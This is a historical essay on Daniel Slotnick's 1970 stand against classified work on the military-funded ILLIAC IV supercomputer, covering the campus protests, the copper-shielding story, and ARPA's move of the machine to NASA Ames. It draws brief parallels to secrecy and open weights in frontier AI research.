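# Daniel Slotnick's refusal of classified work on the ILLIAC IV, and what it implies for secrecy in frontier AI research

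## The ILLIAC IV, its military funding and the kinds of secrecy

The ILLIAC IV was a supercomputer that the University of Illinois designed in the second half of the 1960s with US Defense Department money. Daniel Slotnick, a computer science professor there, conceived the machine and directed the project. In 1970, before the manufacturer had delivered the hardware, Slotnick opposed classified work on it, meaning work with information that a government has formally marked as secret and shares only with cleared people who need it. He also set an open-publication rule, under which everything computed on the machine on campus would become public. The computer went to a guarded NASA site in California instead of the campus, and ran there until 1981.

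There is now a similar dispute over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. Some people want developers to publish that research, some would let companies withhold parts of it, and others would put it under government security rules. Whether the 1970 case is a precedent for any of these positions depends on what Slotnick could make public, who funded it, and what kind of secrecy he refused.

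### The machine and its cost

An ordinary computer of the 1960s applied one instruction at a time to one piece of data. Engineers kept shortening the wiring to make these machines faster, but no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about a foot in a billionth of a second, and by the middle of the decade the gains were getting small. Slotnick's design duplicated the arithmetic hardware many times. A single control unit broadcast each instruction to a set of processing elements, which all carried it out at the same time, each on different numbers in its own small memory.

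Hord (1982), in *The ILLIAC IV*, explains the gain from parallel processing with a stock market example. Sixty-four mathematicians can work out one company's price-earnings ratio no faster than one mathematician can, but they can find the average for the whole New York Stock Exchange faster because each can take different companies. Each of the ILLIAC IV's processing elements could pass numbers directly to its two immediate neighbours and to the two elements eight places away. A program could also switch off individual elements, so that some stopped calculating once their figures passed a set limit while the rest continued.

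The original plan called for 256 processing elements in four groups of 64, and for a billion operations a second. The team built only one group of 64. On suitable work, the finished machine reached about 300 million instructions a second, making it the fastest computer of its day for some problems. It was poorly suited to many others. *A Description of the ILLIAC IV* (1967) warned that this was not a general-purpose computer, and that programmers would have to tune each program by hand or use the hardware very inefficiently.

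ARPA, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA), paid for the project through an Air Force laboratory, the Rome Air Development Center in New York State. Academics at Illinois conceived the project and did much of the managing. The Burroughs Corporation built the machine, with Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor as key subcontractors. According to Gilliam's study of how ARPA ran its parallel-computing projects, Burroughs won the job in 1967 after an eight-month trial period in which RCA and Univac also held contracts. The technical documents named the sponsor plainly. Burroughs' *ILLIAC IV Technical Summary* (1968), for example, credits ARPA and the Air Force at the front.

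The best source on the cost is Howard Falk's 1976 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, which Hord reprints. The university's trustees signed the first contract with the Air Force in February 1966, at an estimated cost of just over $8 million. Funding had passed $24 million by January 1970, and the estimate stood at $31 million by April 1972, when the machine had arrived in California. ARPA had paid about four times the first estimate for a quarter of the planned machine, or some fifteen times as much for each processing element. The Computer History Museum puts the cost at $40 million but gives no breakdown. Falk dates his figures, so they are safer to use, though they stop three years before the machine worked reliably.

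Much of the trouble began with the chips. Texas Instruments had agreed to make chips with 20 logic gates each but could not get them to work in time, so the designers used chips with seven instead. These took up more room on the circuit boards, leaving no space for the thin-film memory on which Burroughs had spent two years and about a million dollars. Slotnick replaced it with semiconductor memory from Fairchild, against the advice of some of his own engineers. Falk estimates that the change of chips alone delayed the project by about two years. So when the campus quarrel broke out in January 1970, Illinois still did not have the computer, and the project depended on a military sponsor for three times the sum the trustees had first agreed to.

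### Slotnick's route to ARPA

Slotnick had worked with military money before the ILLIAC IV. The IEEE Computer Society's *Daniel L. Slotnick*, a profile of him as a 1983 award winner, dates his first thoughts about parallel computers under central control to 1952, when he joined John von Neumann's computer project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He earned a doctorate in applied mathematics in 1956 and from then on consulted on the side for clients including NASA and the Defense Department. In 1960, after working at IBM, he moved to Westinghouse in Baltimore, where he designed a parallel computer called SOLOMON and built small prototypes, one with nine processing elements and one with a hundred.

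The Defense Department and Westinghouse jointly funded SOLOMON, and by Gilliam's account the team grew to around 100 people. Then the project's main sponsor in the department drowned. The sponsor's successor did not support the work in the same way, and the funding stopped. Slotnick left for Illinois in 1965.

Slotnick and Ivan Sutherland, who ran ARPA's computing office, gave different accounts of how Slotnick came to ARPA. Slotnick recalled in a memoir that Sutherland contacted him a month after he arrived at Illinois and proposed starting with a small study. "I absolutely refused," Slotnick wrote. He wanted $2 million at the outset and a contract for $10 million in all, as proof that the agency was committed. Sutherland remembered that Slotnick had come to his office while still at Westinghouse, explained that the company would not let him build what he wanted, and asked where he should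 go.

Gilliam thinks the difference matters little, which is probably right for the history of computing, but it matters somewhat more for judging Slotnick. If Sutherland's memory is correct, Slotnick sought a military sponsor. If Slotnick's own memory is correct, ARPA approached him, but he turned a cautious study into a large defence contract. Either way, he bargained hard for this money, so he did not object to military funding as such in 1965, whatever he objected to in 1970.

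Slotnick must also have had a good idea of what the sponsor wanted. According to Gilliam, ARPA and the armed services had in mind anti-submarine warfare, ballistic missile defence, the army's problem of handling multiple targets, and climate dynamics. A nuclear research office hoped to study deliberate climate modification. Sutherland's own office was interested in code-breaking, fluid flow, economics and processing signals from seismometer arrays. Hord adds reactor design and large problems in linear programming, a technique for finding the best allocation of resources under many constraints.

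Several of these have both military and civilian uses. A program that solves the equations of fluid flow can help design an airliner or a missile, and seismic signals can reveal an earthquake or an underground nuclear test. The parties could, however, divide the machine's time. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Birth of the Computer Age at Illinois*, protests followed when it became public in 1970 that the Defense Department would use two-thirds of that time. In California the proportions were harder to establish. Falk reported in 1976 that NASA's aerodynamics researchers used about 20 percent of the operating time and that the rest went to a "diverse, and often anonymous, group of users". Anonymous work was not necessarily classified, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it was.

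### What a project can open or close

Calling a whole project "open" or "secret" is imprecise, because at least five things in it can each be open or secret: the machine's design, the programs people run on it, the results, the method behind a result, and the finished product.

The military paid for the ILLIAC IV, but its design was quite open. *An Introductory Description of the ILLIAC IV System*, a tutorial for programmers that Denenberg wrote in 1971 with ARPA funding, works through five sample problems and forty of the machine's instructions. The Defense Department's copy is stamped as approved for public release, but the date of the stamp is uncertain. The tutorial's origins are better evidence of openness at the time, since much of its material reflected a graduate course at Illinois and many short seminars. Knowledge of the machine also reached Japan, where by 1976 one of the students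 who had written a thesis on it was managing computer architecture at the laboratories of NTT, the telephone company.

A government can publish how a computer works and still keep secret what it computes. In a public description of the California installation, Hord mentions a special high-speed link that let a remote site process classified data on the ILLIAC IV.

A program can likewise be public while the data it processes is secret. Hord's book describes programs for processing seismic signals on the ILLIAC IV, down to the layout of the input files. A user could have run such a published program on secret recordings.

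Slotnick's open-publication rule concerned results, and one computer could serve both users who published theirs and users who kept them secret. NASA's researchers published aerodynamic calculations from the ILLIAC IV, some of which Hord reprints, while other people, whom Falk could not name, used the same processors on other days.

People can publish a result without revealing the method behind it. Weather forecasting was among the uses planned for the ILLIAC IV, and anyone can read a forecast without learning how the program produced it. AI companies do something similar when they announce a model's test scores and say little about how they trained it. Readers learn what the model can do but cannot repeat the work or check it properly.

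Publishing the design of the ILLIAC IV gave away far less than publishing the weights of a frontier AI model does. The ILLIAC IV was a single machine, and its installation in California needed a computer room of 11,700 square feet and 1.2 megawatts of power. A rival who had read every manual would still have had to find the chip makers, the engineers and tens of millions of dollars. In frontier AI the product is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, cannot recall the copies.

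A developer can also let people use a product without handing it over. Researchers around the United States used the ILLIAC IV through the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, much as people today send requests to a closed model on a company's servers. Conversely, a company may release a model's weights but withhold its training data.

The ILLIAC IV could remain obscure without being classified, because permission to read its documentation did not ensure that many people read it. Hord, writing after the ILLIAC IV had been in service for years, conceded that the documentation had had "quite limited circulation" and that most computer specialists still found the machine mysterious.

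### Three kinds of secrecy

Classification is secrecy imposed by a government. People who hold classified information may share it only with others who have clearance and a need for it, and the researcher who produced it cannot lift the restriction. Defence-funded work is not automatically classified. ARPA paid for both the circuit boards and Denenberg's tutorial, and the Defense Department let the public read the tutorial.

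Withholding is a developer's own decision not to publish, made without a legal order. For example, an AI company might keep a model's weights private because it fears that criminals would use them for cyberattacks. The company can reverse that decision at any time, or it can choose a staged release, in which it publishes in steps and watches for misuse between them.

Commercial secrecy has a different motive, which is to keep competitors from profiting from what a company knows. Trade secret law protects that knowledge against theft, but not against a rival who works it out independently. A patent instead requires the inventor to disclose the design in exchange for a temporary right to stop others from using it. According to the IEEE Computer Society, Slotnick applied in 1962 for the basic patent on centrally controlled parallel processors and received it in 1966.

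Withholding and commercial secrecy are hard to tell apart from outside. A company that cites safety when it declines to publish a training method also keeps the method from its competitors, and it may not know which reason mattered more. Classification is easier to recognise because an official has to impose it. The same training method could fall under all three if a government later classified it.

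Slotnick objected to classified work in 1970, but his open-publication rule would have excluded all three kinds of secrecy. Because it required all results to become public, the Defense Department could not have classified results from the campus machine, the university could not have withheld them on its own judgement, and a company using the computer could not have kept its results as a trade secret. Whether the rule also covered programs and methods depends on his exact words.

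## What Slotnick refused in 1970, and how well it is documented

Slotnick's exact words are hard to recover because most of what people now repeat about his stand comes from recollections from years later. The campus protests against the ILLIAC IV are much better documented. Reporters followed them almost day by day in 1970, and that record explains the opposition he faced.

### The protests against the machine

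On 6 January 1970 the *Daily Illini*, the student newspaper, ran a front-page story headlined "Department of Defense to employ UI computer for nuclear weaponry". The fullest account of what followed is Metz's *Flash Point*, an excerpt from a history of student protest at Illinois. Metz took part in the movement and relies largely on the *Daily Illini*. By his account, the university itself had announced that the Defense Department would get two-thirds of the machine's time. Antiwar students worried most about a line in the story that the computer would "play a vital role in the development of more sophisticated nuclear weaponry".

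Metz writes of an announcement, but according to a University of Illinois Archives timeline of the year, students objected once they discovered the military's share. Both may be right, since the ILLIAC IV was no secret but few students would have known how its time was to be divided. The evidence that it was meant for nuclear weapons work is weaker. Historians do not report warhead design among its planned uses, but a public list might well leave it out, so this does not prove the newspaper wrong.

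The sponsor had also just come under pressure. Falk, in Hord, points out that President Nixon had signed a military procurement act seven weeks before the headline. The act pushed the Defense Department's funding agencies to show the military value of all the research they supported. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, was saying publicly that the department would pay only for work with a "direct, apparent, and clearly documented relationship" to military functions. An official who wanted to keep the ILLIAC IV funded therefore had good reason to stress its military uses, just when many students and some faculty wanted military projects off campus.

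Illinois students had protested before. The University of Illinois Library's *Academic Freedom and Free Speech at U of I* lists a sit-in against Dow Chemical in 1967 and an antiwar moratorium in October 1969. This time a group called Faculty for University Reform made the first demands. A day later the Radical Union, a student group, made equally aggressive demands, calling on the university to cancel the ILLIAC IV immediately and end ROTC, which trained students as military officers. Chancellor Jack Peltason held a teach-in on the computer, but the dispute continued into May.

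The computer's role in the violence of that spring is hard to judge. On 24 February someone threw a firebomb into the ROTC lounge. On 2 March recruiters from General Electric arrived, and three days of rioting began. Police had 21 people in custody by the end of the first day, about 4,500 people marched to the university president's house on the second, and 750 National Guardsmen were on duty by the third. The University of Illinois Archives place the General Electric protest "in wake of Illiac IV controversy", which suggests that one led to the other. Metz attributes the protest to the company's war contracts. His explanation fits the events better, because the crowds broke shop windows and confronted Navy recruiters, and he records no march on the computer's building until May. He dates the first day to Monday 3 March, but that Monday was the 2nd; the 3rd is the date of the newspaper report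 he cites.

By then the computer had become one issue in a much larger strike. At the end of April a Champaign policeman shot dead Edgar Hoults, a 23-year-old Black security guard at a campus bookshop, and Nixon announced that American troops were entering Cambodia. On 4 May National Guardsmen killed four people at Kent State University in Ohio. The next evening a Radical Union meeting at Illinois voted to join a nationwide student strike. It also passed resolutions, almost unanimously, calling for the ILLIAC IV to be cancelled and for an impartial investigation of Hoults's death.

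Those who cared most about the computer had meanwhile regrouped as "The People" and changed their demand. According to Metz, they no longer objected to having the machine on campus, but wanted to stop the Defense Department from using it for particular military purposes. On Wednesday 6 May, the day after a separate meeting of students had voted to cancel the machine, they announced an "Illiaction" because they feared the strike would crowd out their issue. It was planned for Saturday 9 May, with a rally on the main quadrangle and a march to the building under construction for the computer.

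That change brought the protesters much closer to Slotnick's position. As the project's director, he had nothing to offer protesters who wanted it cancelled, but he could partly meet a demand about what the machine would do. It is unclear whether he knew of the change or had any part in it. Metz does not mention him in *Flash Point*.

Some strikers did not want the computer on the agenda. In a letter that the *Daily Illini* printed on 9 May, Virginia Tenzer-Ballard argued that the strike should be about Cambodia and Kent State, and that adding the ILLIAC IV, ROTC and recruitment would confuse newcomers and drive them away. The College of Engineering, whose computer scientists were Slotnick's colleagues, was one of the more conservative parts of the campus, but it had voted to support the strike at a public meeting of students and faculty on 8 May.

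Thousands of people came to the Illiaction rally, but the march that followed never reached the building. Some marchers threw rocks at windows on the way, others sat down in an intersection, and the police arrested eight people. That evening state troopers surrounded the quadrangle and arrested more than a hundred people, apparently at random. The ILLIAC IV was in no danger because Burroughs was still building it in Pennsylvania.

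### Whether Slotnick opposed classified work

Slotnick very probably did oppose classified work on the machine, and the evidence for this is better than for anything else he is said to have refused. He gives his own account in *The Conception and Development of Parallel Processors* (Slotnick 1982), a memoir covering 1953 to 1975. Later histories cite page 27 of it on this point, but they paraphrase him rather than quote him. Their footnote also follows a further statement, that he feared radical students would attack the machine, so it is unclear how much of the preceding text the page supports. They usually say that he "grew" opposed to classified research, which implies that he was not opposed at first.

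Slotnick's memoir dates from 1982, after the Vietnam War had ended in defeat. He had spent millions of dollars of military money during the war, and he might have found it comfortable to remember standing up to the Defense Department. That is no reason to disbelieve him, but it makes a second witness valuable.

The best corroborating witness is Lawrence Roberts, who directed the ARPA office that funded the machine. In Falk's 1976 article, in Hord, Roberts recalled that the university people who might run the computer were unwilling to look at some problems, "maybe the classified ones, maybe just sensitive ones". Slotnick did not publish the memoir until six years later, so it cannot have been Roberts's source. But Roberts did not name Slotnick, and he was unsure exactly what the university people objected to. He was also explaining why ARPA had sent the computer elsewhere, and the university's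 reluctance was a convenient reason to give.

It is much less certain when Slotnick took this position. The box list for the University of Illinois Archives' *ILLIAC I-IV Research and Development Administrative Files, 1954-1975* includes a folder called "ILLIAC IV Security and Classification, 1968-1969", so someone on the project was evidently dealing with classification before the *Daily Illini* ran its headline. The list gives only titles, and the folder might contain only forms about staff clearances or rules for handling design documents. But if it holds a request for secret computing and a refusal from Slotnick, then he acted before the protests and was not giving in to them. If it shows that he accepted secret computing in 1968 without complaint, the protests probably changed his mind.

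Either way, in 1970 he was telling a sponsor which future uses of the ILLIAC IV he did not want on the campus. The machine had not arrived, so he had no secret job to turn away and no running military program to stop.

### The open-publication rule

Later histories also report that Slotnick announced the open-publication rule, and they trace it to the same page of the memoir. Roberts does not corroborate this claim. Falk does not mention the rule in his account of the campus crisis, and neither does Metz. The only evidence for it is Slotnick's own word, as paraphrased by others.

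The paraphrases also differ. In one, Slotnick promised to release all *processing* on the machine, while in another he insisted that all *research* done on it would be published. Suppose a researcher had used a published program to search secret seismic recordings for signs of an underground nuclear test. A rule about processing would have made the recordings and the full output public. A rule about research might have required only an article describing the method and the main findings, so the recordings could have stayed secret.

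A rule about research is more plausible than one about processing, because no computing centre would want to publish every test run and failed program. But a rule about processing would have done more to keep secret work out. Neither paraphrase makes clear whether Slotnick meant to include the programs themselves.

In both versions, Slotnick's rule restricted only what was done with the machine on campus, so ARPA could comply by publishing everything or by putting the computer somewhere else.

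Other universities were making similar demands by then. The Wall Street Journal's *Scholars and Secrecy* (1967) reported that Stanford, New York University and the University of Minnesota were tightening their restrictions on classified contracts. A federation had polled some 300 colleges and universities that summer and found that "a good many" with no earlier policy on secret contracts were beginning to restrict them. A Stanford official said that the Defense Department and other agencies were trying harder to insert "right of review" provisions into contracts that would not normally be classified. Such provisions give the sponsor a say before the researcher publishes, and a rule that everything must be published is an obvious way to counter them.

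Secrecy also interfered with teaching. At the University of Michigan, graduate students on classified projects sometimes had to write two versions of a thesis, one with the secret data for the sponsor and one without it for the degree. A publication rule would have spared students at Illinois from having to do the same.

All this makes Slotnick's rule more credible, since he would have been asking for what other universities already wanted. It also makes the rule look less like a lone act of conscience, and a memoir writer can easily remember a view common among his colleagues as a stand of his own.

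Slotnick probably could not have enforced his refusal. A project director could announce terms, but he could not hold the sponsor to them without a clause in the university's contract or a university policy, and nobody who tells the story cites either. He never had to try because the computer went to California.

Newspapers would probably have reported a public announcement. The obvious places to look are the University of Illinois Archives' folder of ILLIAC IV clippings from 1970 and their copy of a Radical Union pamphlet about the computer. A single report of the open-publication rule from that year would be stronger evidence than all the later paraphrases. Without one, the rule is plausible but rests on second-hand accounts.

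### What a copper room does

There is also a story that ARPA wanted the campus machine room lined with copper, and that Slotnick refused. The copper would shield the room so that a receiver outside couldn't pick up radio signals from the equipment.

A secret computer needs one because every computer unintentionally gives off weak radio signals. A wire emits a signal when its current changes, and in a computer the currents change with the data. Someone with a good antenna and receiver can record the signals from outside the building and try to reconstruct the data, so guards and cleared staff don't prevent this.

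The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts those of other countries, knew of the problem well before 1970. Its declassified history of the subject, *TEMPEST*, opens in 1962 with an officer at a very small intelligence post in Japan. The officer routinely inspected the area within 200 feet of the post's cipher equipment for signs of surveillance, and noticed a carefully concealed antenna, with wires leading from it, under the eaves of a carport at a hospital controlled by the Japanese government. The hospital was across the street, perhaps a hundred feet away. On an open campus, a stranger could presumably have come at least that close to the ILLIAC IV.

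Copper stops radio waves because it conducts electricity so well. An incoming wave drives currents near the surface of the metal, these currents oppose the wave, and it fades as it goes deeper. Engineers measure the fading by the skin depth, the distance over which the field falls to 1/*e* of its strength, or about 37 percent. For a good conductor the skin depth is

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\pi f \mu}}$$

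where $\rho$ is the metal's electrical resistivity, $\mu$ is its magnetic permeability and $f$ is the frequency of the wave. For copper at 1 MHz, a million cycles a second, $\delta$ is about 0.066 mm. A copper sheet 0.5 mm thick is then about 7.6 skin depths thick, and the fraction of the field that gets through is

$$e^{-7.6} \approx \frac{1}{2000}.$$

Each skin depth absorbs about 8.7 decibels, so the sheet absorbs about 66. Power is proportional to the square of the field, so an eavesdropper's antenna would collect roughly a four-millionth of the power it would without the copper.

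This calculation leaves out reflection from the copper, which would improve the shielding, and leaks at the seams, which would weaken it. In practice the leaks matter a great deal. The ILLIAC IV's designers had lowered its clock rate from the planned 25 MHz to 16 MHz. At 16 MHz the skin depth is a quarter of what it is at 1 MHz, so the same sheet is about 30 skin depths thick and should absorb more than 260 decibels. No real room achieves that, because the signal escapes around the door or along a cable instead of through the metal. The sheet absorbs far less at low frequencies. At 10 kHz it is less than one skin depth thick, and absorption only about halves the field.

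Builders therefore take as much care with the openings as with the walls. They solder the joints, fit special doors, filter the power supply, and run cables for classified and unclassified signals along separate routes.

Copper was a reasonable material for the time. In a mailing-list message from an AT&T address, wcs@anchor.ho.att.com (1993) recalled that shielded rooms of twenty years earlier typically used copper screening and were good to about 60 decibels. That is close to the 66 decibels calculated above, but partly by luck, since screening has holes, unlike a solid sheet. By the late 1980s, according to the message, builders were using plywood with thick sheet metal on each side and packing copper wool into the cracks, which achieved 100 to 120 decibels. The message is a weak source, but a copper lining in about 1970 is at least not an anachronism.

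### Whether ARPA asked for copper

No primary source for the copper demand has turned up. Online histories repeat the story without citing anything, even a page of the memoir. Falk quotes both Slotnick and Roberts, and he describes the hardware in enough detail to explain why the California installation needed unusually stable humidity, but he does not mention copper in his account of the campus crisis.

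The nearest thing to support is a recollection by the network engineer John Day. In a message to an internet-history mailing list, *Hesitating to disagree with one of the fath* (the subject line is cut off), Day (2012) called it "wonderfully ironic" that fear of classified research had driven the machine from Illinois. He wrote that the campus building "was not securable", so classified work could not have happened there.

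The building would have been unfit for secret data if Slotnick had refused a copper lining, but also if nobody had ever asked for one, and Day does not mention copper or Slotnick. Day's memory is also unreliable on a related point. Day writes in the same message that the machine was never connected to the ARPANET in California, but Hord, writing while the machine was still in service, describes researchers using it over that network.

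The dates slightly support the story. Lining a room with metal is far easier before the building is finished, and the campus building was already under construction in May 1970, so ARPA would most naturally have raised the matter in 1968 or 1969. The University of Illinois Archives list the folder on security and classification under those years, and another on the machine's power, space and physical needs from 1967 to 1969. A request for shielding might be in either folder, or in neither.

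If ARPA did ask and Slotnick refused, he would have been objecting to the room's purpose rather than its cost. A square room with 12-foot walls and the same floor area as the later one in California, 11,700 square feet, would need about 12 tonnes of copper to cover its floor, walls and ceiling to a thickness of half a millimetre. The doors, filters and labour would have added to the bill, but rising costs had not stopped Slotnick before.

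The copper story, then, is only a possibility, and an argument that uses the 1970 case as a precedent should not rely on it.

### How the demands fit together

The story is appealing partly because it fits the open-publication rule so well. If every result is going to be published, an eavesdropper who picks up the computer's signals gains little more than an early look, so copper shielding is hardly worth paying for. A director who really meant to publish everything could therefore have refused a shielded room on practical grounds alone. The close fit is also a reason to be wary of the story, because someone who knew that Slotnick opposed classified work and wanted everything published might have assumed that he turned down the copper as well, and others could have repeated the assumption as fact.

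The fit is not perfect, because a calculation with public results can use secret data. At Michigan, nine of 42 classified contracts were in a category that counted as classified even if the results were not. A shielded room would still have protected the data in such work. How much need there was for copper shielding therefore depends on which version of Slotnick's rule is correct. If all processing had to become public, secret data could not have gone into the machine, and the shielding would have had almost nothing to protect. If only research had to be published, ARPA could have accepted the rule and still reasonably asked for shielding.

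Refusing the copper shielding would have made the publication rule harder to undo. A later director could have quickly dropped the rule, or ARPA could have negotiated exceptions when the contract next came up. But if the building had been finished without shielding, the Defense Department would have had to rebuild the room before using it for classified work.

Publication also addressed the worry behind the headline of 6 January. People at Illinois could not tell what the Defense Department would do with its two-thirds of the time, because a computer working on a warhead looks the same from outside as one working on the weather. Physicists and engineers on the campus could have learned what the machine had been doing by reading the published results. The government would not have let anyone publish a new warhead design, so the rule let Slotnick keep nuclear weapons design off the machine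 without listing forbidden subjects.

Slotnick would not have kept the military off the ILLIAC IV. The Defense Department could have used its hours on the machine for unclassified studies of missile defence or submarine detection, and published them all. The People wanted to stop specific military purposes, and the rule against classified work would have stopped only some of them. A published calculation would not always have revealed its purpose either, since several of the planned uses were both military and civilian.

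Readers on the campus also could not have known from published papers alone whether somebody had run a job and never written it up. To find out, they would have needed a log of every program and the hours it took to compare with the publications. No account of Slotnick's rule mentions such a log.

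## Why the computer went to NASA instead of the campus

In January 1971 ARPA decided to install the ILLIAC IV at NASA's Ames Research Center on Moffett Field, a Navy airfield south of San Francisco. The University of Illinois administration had approved installing the computer on campus despite the protests. The university was also one of six organisations that applied when ARPA invited bids in 1970 to house and run the machine.

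The Illinois bid would be worth finding because it may show whether the open-publication rule was ever a formal condition or only something Slotnick said. A university that wanted to operate the machine would presumably have told ARPA what work it would accept.

Ames was eager to have the computer. According to a NASA history cited in Brennek's personal research notes, *ILLIAC IV at NASA Ames Research Center, 1972-1981*, the physicist Edward Teller told Hans Mark, the director of Ames, that the machine might be available. Mark sent two senior colleagues to ARPA, where they promised to get it working and to repay the agency's investment with results in computational fluid dynamics, the calculation of how air and liquids flow.

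There are four possible explanations for why ARPA preferred Ames: fear that protesters would attack the computer, a 1969 law on military research, doubt that a university could run such a machine, and the wish to use it for classified or sensitive work. More than one may be true, but some have much better evidence than others.

### Fear of an attack

On 24 August 1970 a truck bomb wrecked Sterling Hall, which housed the Army Mathematics Research Center at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. It killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who was working there overnight, and injured three other people. Anyone planning to put a military-funded computer on another Midwestern campus must have thought about the bombing.

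Brennek calls the bombing the "proximate alarm bell" for the ILLIAC IV, but quotes nobody at ARPA who said so. ARPA began to consider other sites after the spring protests, and it is unclear whether it invited bids before or after the bombing on 24 August. If it invited them before, the bombing cannot have started the search, though it could still have counted against Illinois when ARPA compared the proposals. There is also a story that someone tried to bomb the Illinois computer laboratory on Christmas Eve 1970, just before the decision. Brennek looked for evidence of this and found none.

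Falk, in Hord, says that people in government were increasingly determined to keep the machine "in a protected, secure environment away from any campus". That suggests fear of an attack, but secret work would also have needed a protected site, and Falk does not distinguish between these reasons. Fear probably played some part, but there is no good evidence that it was the deciding reason.

### The law of November 1969

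The Mansfield Amendment, a section of the defense procurement act, barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Senator William Fulbright introduced it, but Senator Mike Mansfield was its most vocal defender.

The law cannot explain the move by itself, because it restricted the purpose of research, not its location. The ILLIAC IV had the same military uses in Illinois as in California. When the department reviewed its research under the new test, about 4 percent of projects failed, none of them ARPA's. Congress had also relaxed the test by the time ARPA chose Ames. The next year's act, passed in October 1970, required only "a potential relationship" to a military function.

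The law did make Slotnick an awkward partner for ARPA, which now had to convince Congress that its projects had military value while he was trying to convince the campus that this one was mainly civilian. He told the *Daily Illini* in January 1970 that he would not have dealt with the Defense Department if he could have got $30 million from the Red Cross. He called some people on the department's military side "dangerous fools" and said the military applications were the department's interest, not his.

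ARPA officials remembered this for years. Eberhardt Rechtin, who directed the agency until 1970, later complained that the Illinois group had given in to pressure. Stephen Lukasik, Rechtin's deputy and successor, said he was personally hurt by such incidents because he believed ARPA had given university scientists unusual freedom. Neither man said this was why the machine went to Ames, but the project director's public insults to the sponsor cannot have helped the Illinois bid.

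### Doubt that a university could run the machine

Lawrence Roberts of ARPA gave the closest thing to an insider's explanation. He told Falk that ARPA had mainly wanted to find the best people to operate the computer. It had asked whether the university was the right organisation to manage "a large operational undertaking", and the answer was "generally no".

Lukasik had said something similar closer to the event. Early in 1971, as ARPA's acting director, he told Congress that Ames had made the cheapest offer and that the reviewers had unanimously rated its management plan the best. He denied any connection with events on the Illinois campus. That denial is hard to accept in full, because Lukasik would not have wanted to tell Congress that students could drive a defence project out of a university.

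The record does support his complaint about management. The project was far over budget. Gilliam describes growing strain between Slotnick and faculty outside the project, which was spending about a million dollars a month inside an academic department. The university eventually moved the project into a separate centre. Around the time of the decision, ARPA also stopped using the Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, as its contracting agent. The laboratory had no student protesters, so ARPA was evidently unhappy with how the project was run as well as with the campus.

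Ames did not get the computer working quickly either. Burroughs delivered it in the spring of 1972, but it took more than three years to run reliably. Hord describes programmers who divided the 64 processing elements into three groups of 21, ran the same calculation on each, and accepted the answer if two groups agreed. If none did, the program went back and repeated the calculation. During a four-month overhaul that began in June 1975, workers found thousands of manufacturing faults and replaced 110,000 unreliable resistors. Illinois would have received the same faulty hardware, so the delay in California does not show that the university would have done better.

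### Classified and sensitive work

Roberts's second reason, given in the same statement, was that the university people were reluctant to look at some classified or sensitive problems. This is hard to separate from his doubts about management. If the Defense Department has paid for a computer and the operator turns away some of the department's jobs, the department will think the operator is doing badly, however well the machine runs.

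Slotnick's opposition to classified work therefore probably counted against Illinois. It is less clear that ARPA already had a particular secret job in mind. The machine's later use shows that ARPA valued the freedom to run secret work, but the first large secret job Hord describes began almost five years after the decision.

The last two of the four explanations have the best support, because Roberts gave both himself. The protests made both problems worse. However, Roberts was speaking five years later, and ARPA's written evaluation of the six bids would be better evidence than his memory.

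### A secret first year

The computer became operational in November 1975. From then until October 1976, it worked almost exclusively on the Fixed/Mobile Experiment, which ARPA's Tactical Technology Office sponsored. Other users had to use whatever time was left. According to Hord, the experiment was classified Secret, so the staff had to secure the ILLIAC IV and set up an encrypted high-speed link to a remote site. The main contractor for the programs was Ensco, a company in Springfield, Virginia.

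This helps to explain Falk's report in October 1976 that often anonymous users took up about 80 percent of the operating time. If Hord is right, one secret project must have taken most of that share. Falk also mentioned "a large-scale experiment with real-time data" without naming its sponsor. This was probably the same project, since Hord elsewhere describes the secret project as a real-time experiment for the Defense Department.

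The ILLIAC IV's simple software made it easier to keep secret and public work apart. The machine had almost no operating system. One user took over the whole machine, ran a job and released it to the next, so secret and public programs never ran at the same time. The staff would still have had to clear secret data from the memory and disks before the next user began.

Hord says that the experiment's details cannot be discussed. Brennek reports a common view that it processed intercepted signals but cites no source. Submarine detection is at least as likely, though this is a guess based on the experiment's name and ARPA's interests. The name would suit an experiment that combined fixed and moving listening stations, and ARPA had planned from the start to use the machine for anti-submarine warfare.

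The evidence of unclassified work on underwater sound is much firmer. *NRL/ARPANET Remote Data Collection, Processing, and Display Terminal* (Fisher, 1977) describes how the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington used the ILLIAC IV to process more than 800 hours of recordings from the autumn of 1973. The laboratory wanted to know whether sounds from a source in the ocean could still be matched after travelling long distances to widely separated stations.

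To match two recordings, a program shifts one in time and multiplies it by the other, sample by sample. If the same sound lines up in both, the products add up to a large total; otherwise they mostly cancel. Movement complicates this, because a source that approaches one station and recedes from another sounds slightly higher at the first. The program therefore has to try small changes of time scale as well. In outline, it calculates

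$$C(\tau,\delta)=\sum_t x(t)\,y\big((1+\delta)t+\tau\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two recordings, $\tau$ is the trial delay and $\delta$ is the trial change of scale. The values of $\tau$ and $\delta$ that give the largest total are the best estimate of the difference in arrival time and the effect of motion.

A typical run in Fisher tried 33 delays and 33 changes of scale, or 1,089 combinations. It used five streams of data, one for the original sound and four from receiving stations. Matching each stream with itself and every other stream made 15 pairings, so a full run needed 16,335 totals for each stretch of recording. This suited the ILLIAC IV's parallel design well. A researcher in Washington could send new settings over the ARPANET during the day, and the results would be ready the next morning.

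The difference in arrival time between two stations places the source on a curve, and a third station can narrow the position. In this study, the researchers recorded the original sound on board a ship. A navy searching for a submarine would have no such recording, but it could still compare the signals received at two stations.

The Navy's report on the underwater sound study was cleared for public release. Slotnick's rule might have allowed this study on campus, depending on whether the rule required the recordings themselves to be published. Any version of the rule would have excluded the Fixed/Mobile Experiment.

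### What stayed open at Ames

ARPA and NASA ran the computer jointly through the Institute for Advanced Computation, which they set up in 1971. Outside researchers could reach it over the ARPANET, experimentally from about 1973 and as a regular service from November 1975, so they did not need to enter the guarded site. Most of the institute's own staff worked in a separate office in Sunnyvale.

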